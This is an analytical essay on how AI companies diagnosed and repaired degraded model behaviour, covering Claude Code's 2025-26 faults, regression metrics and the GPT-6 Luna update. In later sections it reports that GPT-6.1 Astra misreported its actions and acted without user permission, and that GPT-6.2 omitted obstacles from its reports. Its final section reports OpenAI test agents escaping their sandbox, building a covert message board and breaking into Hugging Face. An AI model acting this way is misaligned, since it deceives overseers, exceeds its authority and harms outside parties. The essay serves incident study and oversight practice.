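| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5), 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 |
| Lower default reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
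| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These dates come from Anthropic, which gives the start of the compiler fault as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The fix for the misdirected requests reached the last platform on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began. The last column gives the time from release to fix, so it combines the time people took to notice a fault, diagnose it and decide what to do.

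### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In summer 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers to run its Sonnet 4 model with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. From 5 August, its routing software mistakenly sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers for reasons Anthropic did not explain.

On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the way they spread requests among servers. This misdirected many more requests, including 16 per cent of those to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misdirected, while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud had far less trouble.

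A test can easily miss a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests. If Claude has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone will typically move its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8 per cent of the questions to a server where Claude always fails would lower the score by only about 0.6 points. To detect such a fault, a test also has to go through the software that directs customers' requests to servers. Anthropic's evaluations apparently did not go through it, since the company later promised to run them continuously on the live service to catch this kind of error.

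### Corrupted output and an incomplete rollback

On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The company found part of this problem quickly. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted a notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given some worse answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. The cause was an update to the software that runs the models, and engineers had rolled it back. They had since found the same problem in Opus 4. The notice almost certainly describes the fault that corrupted the output, because the models and dates match closely.

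However, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September. Anthropic has not explained the five extra days. Its engineers may have thought Sonnet 4 was unaffected, or been unable to separate these complaints from those about misdirected requests, which multiplied on 29 August. In either case, they undid the bad update without finding every model that had received it.

### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

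Claude generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. The software then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token.

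In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for that case. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. Two steps that should have produced the same most probable word could then produce different ones.

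An invented example shows how the software could drop the most likely word. Suppose that word has a probability of 0.4005. One step works in 32 bits and records 0.4005 as the highest probability. Another step uses the 16-bit format, which can only represent numbers about 0.002 apart near 0.4, so it rounds the same word's probability to 0.4004. If the software then keeps only the words that reach the recorded highest probability, it keeps none, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4005.

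On 26 August, engineers deployed new selection code that fixed the rounding problem. They removed the workaround in the same update because they believed it was no longer needed.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different, unknown bug. Ranking every candidate word exactly takes time, especially when the model is spread over many chips, so the software used a faster approximate method. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable words it returned, where they hardly matter. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

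The bug was hard to study because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result depended on which operations ran before and after the ranking, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same code ran correctly on ordinary processors.

Engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and rolled that model's software back on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's series of notices to customers, announced on 9 September that the company had found and resolved two separate faults and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September, eight days after the Haiku rollback, engineers noticed complaints from Opus 3 users that fitted the compiler bug, and the notices added that one of the two faults had also affected Opus 3. As with the corrupted output, engineers had fixed the model in which they saw the fault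 before they knew how widely it occurred.

The rollbacks presumably restored the workaround along with the older code, which would have hidden the compiler bug again without removing it. For a lasting repair, the engineers switched to exact ranking. They had avoided it because it used to be too slow, but found during the investigation that the slowdown was now small.

The engineers had reproduced the rounding problem and could explain it, so removing the workaround was not careless. It would have been safer, though, to fix the rounding in one update and remove the workaround in a later one. Amazon's engineers split risky changes into two updates in this way. If answers had become worse only after the second update, the engineers would have known to investigate the workaround's removal.

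### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints in spring 2026 concerned Claude Code and two related products. The models themselves had not changed, and outside developers who used them directly saw no decline.

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to medium. In its own tests, the medium setting made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it let customers do more before reaching their usage limits. A message in the tool explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most of them left the setting at medium even after designers made it easier to find.

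This decision fits poorly with Anthropic's 2025 promise that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. The company could reply that it had changed only a default, which any user could change back, and not the model. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company's admission that demand had stretched its infrastructure and its insistence that the faults had specific technical causes. Nothing published so far shows whether saving computing power was among the motives.

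The bug of 26 March came from another attempt to save time and money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it edited a file or ran a test. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of each recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. It deletes this copy after a period of inactivity, and a user who returns later has to pay to have the whole conversation processed again. The engineers wanted to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

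Their code also deleted the older reasoning at every later step. After one long break, Claude kept only its latest piece of reasoning for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message during a task, Claude could lose even the reasoning behind that task. It kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

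Anthropic described sessions left for an hour or longer as a corner case. Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recent ones, and he had 11 of them open as he wrote. He is an unusually heavy user, but the people who depend most on a coding tool may well be the ones who leave sessions open overnight.

Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt on 16 April with the release of a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The limit was 25 words between actions such as reading a file, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor,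 so they withdrew the instruction. They probably caught this fault within four days because they were already searching for others.

Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the instruction. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one of them still found demands for brevity in the prompt after Anthropic announced the removal. But the phrase he quoted, "short and concise", does not appear in the withdrawn instruction, so he may have found a different one.

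It is hard to tell how much worse Claude Code became overall. Nolan reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 per cent fall in the quality of Claude's code. The 3 per cent figure covers only the length limit on one evaluation, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Neither measures the combined effect of the three changes.

### Why diagnosis took weeks

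Anthropic had some reason to doubt the first complaints. Willison remarked in 2025 that people often say a model has got worse when it hasn't. Reports began in early August 2025, and the company opened an investigation only late that month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. In 2026 it began investigating in early March, soon after the first change, but again had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation.

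Overlapping faults made the complaints hard to interpret. When a single change causes a problem, engineers can look for it by asking when the trouble began and what the affected users have in common. In both periods, the answers differed between groups of users. Fixing one fault also did not end the complaints. Engineers restored the old reasoning setting on 7 April, but Claude kept losing its reasoning in some sessions for another three days, and the length limit was introduced within a week of that second repair. Someone watching only the number of complaints could easily have concluded that the repairs were not working.

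An exchange in early April shows how a correct but incomplete explanation can delay the full one. VentureBeat reports that on 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. She argued that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News four days later. He pointed to the medium setting and to a February change that let the model decide how long to think. He also warned that another update had hidden Claude's reasoning from users' stored files, which probably distorted her results.

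These were reasonable points, and the decline she described began before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. But Cherny did not mention the bug that was discarding Claude's reasoning, which his colleagues fixed four days later. They needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause, so they had probably begun searching by then, though he may not have known what they would find. The medium setting had made Claude less capable, and this true explanation left less reason to look for another. Cherny also defended the setting as the best balance for most users, but Anthropic reversed it the next day.

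Some customers also told Nolan's magazine or wrote online that Anthropic's public explanations had made them doubt their own judgement, and several cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic depends on customers to report faults, and they may be less willing to do so if they expect the company to blame them.

Privacy rules slowed the engineers in 2025 by preventing them from freely reading conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. When someone got a bad answer and didn't report it, the engineers had little to examine. The rules protect people who may have told Claude about their health or their employer's secrets, and dropping them to make debugging easier would be hard to justify. The rules also make voluntary reports more valuable. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with finding the 2026 faults.

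In 2026 the engineers also had trouble reproducing the bug that discarded reasoning. An experiment on the company's internal servers affected how messages queued. Separately, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. An engineer who suspected a fault and tested the customer version could therefore still see nothing wrong.

### Faults that no alarm could hear

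Bainbridge's remarks on hidden faults fit these events better than her remarks on skill. In 1983, engineers often listed "graceful degradation", the ability to get gradually worse instead of stopping, among the advantages of people over machines. Bainbridge warned against building it into computers because it makes a failure harder to notice. Claude degraded in this way. It still answered, and the answers were often good enough, so monitors that count errors or measure delays had little to detect.

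After the corrupted output, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. These tests resemble the alarms she recommended. A similar alarm might have been possible for the bug that discarded reasoning. Each affected session repeatedly failed to use its cached copy. Software can count such failures, and Anthropic says it manages its caches carefully. An alarm on these failures in sessions resumed after a long break could have pointed to the bug within days. An alarm on the overall failure rate might not have, if few sessions were affected at any one time.

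Anthropic's engineers also had trouble with what Bainbridge called working storage, the knowledge of what the system is doing at the moment. Her plant workers built it up by watching the plant, but Anthropic's engineers continually change parts of their system, and watching for longer would not have told any one of them which change had reached which customers. They needed records that showed this, and Anthropic admitted that in 2025 it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day engineers changed how traffic was distributed, nobody immediately connected the two.

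The staff used Claude Code every day, which should have given them a good sense of how it worked. But many of them used a version built for testing new features, which differed slightly from the one customers had.

Neither postmortem describes the engineers' training or any practice they had in diagnosing a fall in quality, so these cases cannot show whether their skills had faded. The compiler work suggests they were highly capable, since they reduced an erratic bug to a small program that the compiler's developers could run. Regular drills on earlier faults would probably have helped little with that bug, but they might have encouraged the more general habit of checking every model for a fault found in one.

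### What the promises of 2025 covered

After the first period, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous evaluation of the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports. These seem to have helped. In 2026 its engineers could immediately confirm that the software running the models was working properly, which they could not do the summer before, and none of the new faults were in that software.

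The new faults lay in Claude Code, the product built around the models. However often engineers run an evaluation that sends questions straight to a model, it will not reveal that Claude Code discards reasoning after an hour's break. To find that bug, someone has to think of leaving a session idle and returning to it. The tools for investigating reports may have shortened the search, but it still took more than a week. In both years, the tests covered too little of what customers did.

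In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to wait before releasing any change that might make Claude less intelligent, and then to release it gradually.

The company also promised to improve its automated code reviewer, which uses Claude to look for bugs in proposed changes. Engineers had tested the reviewer on the code that caused the reasoning to be discarded. Opus 4.7 found the bug when they gave it all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug, and the engineers already knew where it was when they chose what to show the model. Anthropic did not say how many false warnings either model gave. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, so a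 team using only released models could not have used it in time.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), published in July, is an interview with two members of the team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They said that a named person now has to approve any change to the system prompt, and that different models have different prompts. They also said that after an incident, the team adds the code that caused it to the tests for the automated reviewer. Willison asked whether they could be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved Claude's output, and Wu said they could not.

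Wu also said that employees get new features before customers do. This helps the team find faults early, but it makes the promise about the public version harder to keep, because employees testing unreleased features are not using the same software as customers. Anthropic can do both if enough staff stay on the public version, but it has not published how many do.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August to speed up Anthropic's website and desktop app. By the team's own account, none of the changes caused an incident that customers noticed, and none needed a rollback. Engineers put the risky ones behind nearly 200 feature flags, switches that can turn off a single change without a new release. They can use a flag to undo a mistake in moments if they know which change caused it, but that may be harder to work out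 after 3,000 changes in two weeks. The team's record also covers only the faults that somebody has noticed. In August 2025, for example, some requests to Claude had been going to the wrong servers for weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation.

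## Repairs that mend one behaviour and damage another

Engineers can use a feature flag to turn off one change to a program without affecting the rest, but they can't do this with something a model learned in training. A fine-tuning repair can remove one fault and cause others in seemingly unrelated answers. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to make its answers shorter and less flattering, but the new version also made more factual errors and scored lower on tests of health advice. Someone at OpenAI had to decide whether this trade was acceptable. People have had little practice at such decisions and get little feedback on how well they chose.

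### Why a repair to the weights can spread

Software patches can have side effects too, as Knight's engineers found. But a programmer can usually search for every part of a program that depends on the code she wants to change. A model uses the same weights to answer questions about tax and about rashes, so nobody can list in advance which answers a change to those weights will affect.

A toy model with two weights shows how repairing one behaviour can damage another. Suppose raising the first weight by one adds 2 to the score of a flattering reply, and raising the second by one adds 1. Engineers train against flattery by lowering the weights by 0.2 and 0.1, which cuts the flattering reply's score by 0.5. If a useful medical warning gains 1 for each unit of the first weight, the same step cuts its score by 0.2, although no training example mentioned medicine. An answer that loses 1 for each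 unit of the first weight and gains 2 for each unit of the second would keep the same score, because the two effects cancel out. Real models have billions of weights, so in practice engineers have to test for side effects.

*Catastrophic forgetting* usually means that a model loses older knowledge when it learns something new. *FlipGuard* (2024), a paper on regressions caused by training on people's preferences, distinguishes this from a model getting worse at the same task after an update. Engineers can easily miss the latter if the model's average score on the task goes up.

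### Counting what a repair breaks

The negative flip rate measures this damage as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced it for image classifiers, and researchers now also use it for language models.

Suppose engineers test a repair on 1,000 prompts, 900 of which the old model answered correctly. The repair fixes 60 of the 100 failures but breaks 40 previously correct answers.

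| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent, and the negative flip rate is 4 per cent. The accuracy figures alone would not show that the repair broke any answers, because the rise depends only on the difference between the number mended and the number broken. Accuracy would also reach 92 per cent if the repair mended 20 answers and broke none, or if it mended all 100 failures and broke 80 other answers.

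*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. In the example, this is 4 per cent divided by 8 per cent, so the update caused half of the new model's errors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) count broken answers as a share of those the old model got right, which here gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4 per cent. Published rates are therefore not always comparable.

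Chance can also mislead engineers. If a repair were equally likely to mend or break an answer, 100 changed answers would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about one time in 18. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of answering each prompt correctly, engineers comparing two runs of it would find a negative flip rate of about 9 per cent without having changed anything. Sheng and Lu avoided this randomness by making each model pick its most probable next word every time. Engineers who test a chatbot as the public uses it would have to ask each question several times.

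Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive versions of small, openly available models. Each new version was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. But on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 per cent of the predecessor's successes. In another case, a model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its new version named the howler monkey.

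*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60 per cent in some general upgrades, and more flips where the overall gain was smaller. That is discouraging for repairs, which may hardly change overall accuracy. But the figures may not apply to a narrow repair, and some of the high ones came from a summarising task scored on a continuous scale, where even a slightly lower score can count as a flip.

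Engineers could keep both versions running and send only the riskiest questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 per cent of questions. In one programming test, it corrected 29.4 per cent of the answers the update had broken and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points, but this was the only clear gain among the three cases they describe. The old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers could not find a single warning sign that worked on every test. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of a broken answer when they already knew which old answers were right, but only a little better than guessing when they did not.

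Another approach is to limit what the repair can do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to make a model decline questions it cannot answer while leaving its other answers unchanged. A repair like this can withhold a correct answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one, and the researchers use separate test data to limit how many correct answers it withholds. The method would not help with flattery, because engineers want to remove the flattery and keep the rest of the answer.

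### The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 as a low-cost model, at first mainly for its work and coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). On 7 October it brought Luna to ordinary conversations on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. On 29 October it replaced that version with one meant to answer more briefly and with less flattery, presumably made by training the model further. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans get the new version only after they use up their GPT-6 messages. Infobae (2026) reported the results from an addendum to OpenAI's safety report.

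The table adds August's scores for the previous generation, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Higher scores are better, and the four HealthBench scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
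| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | – | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The August column is only a rough guide, because OpenAI may have changed its settings or graders since then. It can also make mistakes in running these tests. In September it corrected its HealthBench results for another model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with the wrong configuration.

The fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points, which is how far chance typically moves it. If the old version's score has a similar standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and chance alone would produce a change of three points or more in either direction only about one time in 40. The 0.8-point fall on HealthBench Professional could much more easily be due to chance.

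Shorter answers do not explain the lower health scores. The average answer shrank by 12 per cent, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. In August, OpenAI deducted 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000, so that models could not gain by padding their answers. If it used the same rule in October and the average lengths come from that test, the shorter answers alone should have raised the new version's adjusted score by 2.3 points. The adjusted score instead fell by 2.2 points, so the unadjusted score would have fallen by about 4.5.

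The new version also had higher error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures of factual accuracy, though lower ones than August's Luna. These are probably the measures that OpenAI described in August, when it used three sets of difficult prompts:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models
- medical, legal and financial questions where a mistake could be costly

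For each set, an AI grader with web access measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. Shorter answers could raise the first share without adding errors if the model left out safe claims and kept riskier ones. But shortening an answer would not add an error to one that had none. If the same measures were used in October, more answers contained an error, so some that had been free of errors must have gained one. The total does not show how many, because answers that were fixed offset those that were broken. Prompts taken from old failures also show more of what a repair fixed than of what it broke.

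### Who decided that the trade was acceptable

OpenAI had reason to want less flattery, since it had withdrawn the April 2025 version of GPT-4o because of it. People may also read a short answer more carefully than a long one. But the website Mixed, which Infobae cites, pointed out that OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. The public could therefore see some of what the update had made worse, but not how much it had reduced flattery. The fall on MentalHealthBench is especially awkward because vulnerable people are among those flattery can harm most.

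OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published three weeks after the Luna update, describes how the company decides on releases. A model has to pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The post does not name the people who approved the update or indicate whether either body considered it.

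OpenAI did explain a similar choice in August. An updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers on that subject, and it promised to keep monitoring. Outsiders can judge this reasoning, although they cannot check the experiments.

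It would help if the company set a limit on acceptable damage before testing an update. Researchers already train models under a limit on the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a company could set a similar limit for health questions. Staff would still have to choose the limit, but they would do so without a finished update waiting for release.

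### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A month before the Luna update, OpenAI had refused a trade of this kind. On 28 September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model that it had planned to launch in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

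The same model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within what the user had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Training could produce such a trade-off if engineers reward a model for finishing tasks, because a model that stops to ask permission may miss the reward.

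OpenAI has not published a rule that explains why it withheld Astra and released Luna, but the two models differ in what they can damage. Astra can operate a user's computer, and some of its actions may be impossible to undo. Pearl recalls another AI agent that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission. Luna's users can check an answer before they act on it, though many who ask about their health probably do not. Astra's regressions also came after a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so OpenAI's staff had strong reasons to be strict about permission.

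Because OpenAI found the faults before the release, it did not need a rollback and users kept GPT-6 Astra. Scrapping the new version still had drawbacks for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, because it has a financial incentive to release its best model and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to be able to assess models before release. Such assessments are more practical for a new flagship model than for an update like Luna's, which came only three weeks after the version it replaced.

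OpenAI said it would work on the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and build later versions on the same base model, the trained network underneath it, so it chose to retrain rather than start again. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back its predecessor.

The repair seems to have only partly worked. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Similar dishonesty was part of the reason OpenAI withheld the earlier version. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on that withheld version.

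GPT-6.2 had also become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. The model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good test results are less reassuring, because it may behave differently in real use.

### Choosing between a rollback, new instructions and retraining

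| Remedy | When it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An earlier version lacks the fault, and users can manage without the update's benefits for a while | The earlier version's own faults return |
| New instructions or settings | The harm is urgent, or the instructions caused it | The tendency remains in the weights if training put it there |
| Retraining | No earlier version is good enough, or the update is too valuable to give up | Other behaviours may change, and testing takes time |

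Staff could have rolled Luna back, since the previous version was only three weeks old. That would probably have restored the better health scores, but also the longer, more flattering answers. Going back to August's model might have raised the main HealthBench score further while increasing factual errors. No version was best at everything, so staff would have had to decide which faults mattered most before choosing a version to restore.

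New instructions are the fastest remedy, and engineers can undo them just as fast by deleting them, which OpenAI's engineers could not do with a habit in Luna's weights. Anthropic also tried to shorten its model's answers in 2026, but did so with a line in Claude Code's system prompt. Its engineers found that line by removing parts of the prompt and repeating the tests, and deleted it four days after releasing it.

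Instructions can also cause serious harm quickly. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic abuse on the social network X. xAI said that the underlying model had not changed, but that an update to the surrounding software had added instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about causing offence. These instructions were active for about 16 hours. Staff turned off Grok's replies on X, found the lines responsible by experiment and removed them. Turning off the replies first was right because it stopped the abuse before anyone knew which lines were responsible.

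A company can also change what a model will answer without retraining it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. It refused 9.4 per cent of a set of questions about biological risks, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent. Because the weights stay the same, this kind of change carries less risk of damaging other skills than retraining does.

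Retraining makes most sense when there is no good version to restore. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Earlier models had also been weak here, so a rollback would not have helped. OpenAI reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory responses, but those figures cover only the behaviour it set out to improve. A full judgement of the repair would also need to count the cases elsewhere that the previous model handled correctly and the updated one gets wrong.

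Few people have much practice at each of these choices. A company may release many updates but seldom has to withdraw one because of how the model behaves, and a flattering chatbot has little in common with an agent that acts without permission. Staff also learn slowly from the decisions they make, because someone who accepts a two-point drop in a model's score on a health test may never hear from the people who got worse advice. Without the feedback that Bainbridge thought operators need, even staff who approve an update every month could remain inexperienced at judging what it damages.

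## How OpenAI's staff responded to warning signs before and after the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble since late May. Days before the intrusion, they rebuilt a service that the agents had compromised and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI later paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for an incident, in both cases before the company had found or explained every fault.

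A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, played a smaller part and ran without its usual safeguards in these tests. This was not a failure of a deployed model, because no update to a public service had gone wrong. But as in the earlier cases, OpenAI's on-call staff had to notice an unfamiliar fault, find out what it was and decide whether to stop a system that their colleagues were using.

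### What staff knew, and when

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents in a test and advise that the test need not stop |
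| 4 July | Heavy use by agents brings down a service that supplies them with software |
| 5 July | Responders find that an intruder has gained administrator access to the service, and take it offline |
| 6 July | Responders bring a rebuilt service online |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's systems, and nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
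| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | Staff link this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the intrusion |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in and that OpenAI's name had come up in its investigation.

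None of OpenAI's alarms detected the intrusion itself. The alert of 19 July concerned something else the agents were doing, inside OpenAI's own network. Without that alert, OpenAI would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had found OpenAI's name.

### A repair that restored the conditions for the fault

The service that failed on 4 July let agents get software packages without a direct connection to the internet. The agents had found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Their heavy use then brought it down.

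Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours later. They cancelled the agents' credentials, kept the old service's data for investigation, closed the route that had given the agents administrator access, and told the software's maker about the flaw.

However, OpenAI ran the same model on the same test again. It had trained the model while agents could already exchange messages through the service, and wiping the messages did not undo what the model had learned. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and OpenAI later concluded that these were a major reason the agents looked for other ways out. The rebuilt service also had weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart,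 and were exchanging messages by that afternoon.

The repair seemed to hold at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so the new restrictions would have appeared to work to anyone who checked that day. But if agents made those attempts, the behaviour had not stopped.

Engineers usually restore a service to a working state. On 6 July, that meant a service that supplied software to agents, the same connection the agents had exploited. A full repair would also have had to address the agents' behaviour, but the responders had little reason to consider that while they were treating the incident as an outage and a break-in.

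### How knowledge stayed with the people who had it

In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Another team at OpenAI had seen a message in late May, and on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the responders opened their incident.

Knowing that the agents were communicating might have changed the repair. Closing a hole in a service is a reasonable response when a single agent has found it, but hundreds of agents that can share what they find may soon find another. Engineers then have good reason to keep the tests switched off until they have cut the agents' communication. The responders would have known to look for a new way of leaving messages, though they might still have missed it.

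Bainbridge's plant workers came in early to get a feel for the process before they took over. An engineer joining an incident at a large company can't get that feel from the screens alone, because some of what has happened is known only to colleagues who may not realise it is relevant. This problem is different from skill decay. The July responders seem to have been good at rebuilding services, and nothing suggests that they once knew how to recognise a group of cooperating agents and then forgot. OpenAI did not report whether they had ever rehearsed such an incident.

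### Why the June alert did not stop the test

OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that the test measured whether a model could find and exploit software weaknesses, so staff could easily mistake suspicious activity for part of the test. Cloudflare's staff made a similar mistake when they took an internal fault for one of the attacks they had been seeing. OpenAI's staff may also have trusted the barriers around the test environment.

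Their advice looks worse now than it could have then. Outsiders don't know how many such alerts OpenAI received or how many turned out to be harmless, and staff who stopped testing after every alert would get little done. But no customer depended on this test. Stopping it for a few days would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results, so a stop would have been worthwhile even if the staff were not very worried.

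In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. The blog post is franker, because there OpenAI admitted an error of judgement and not only a missed chance.

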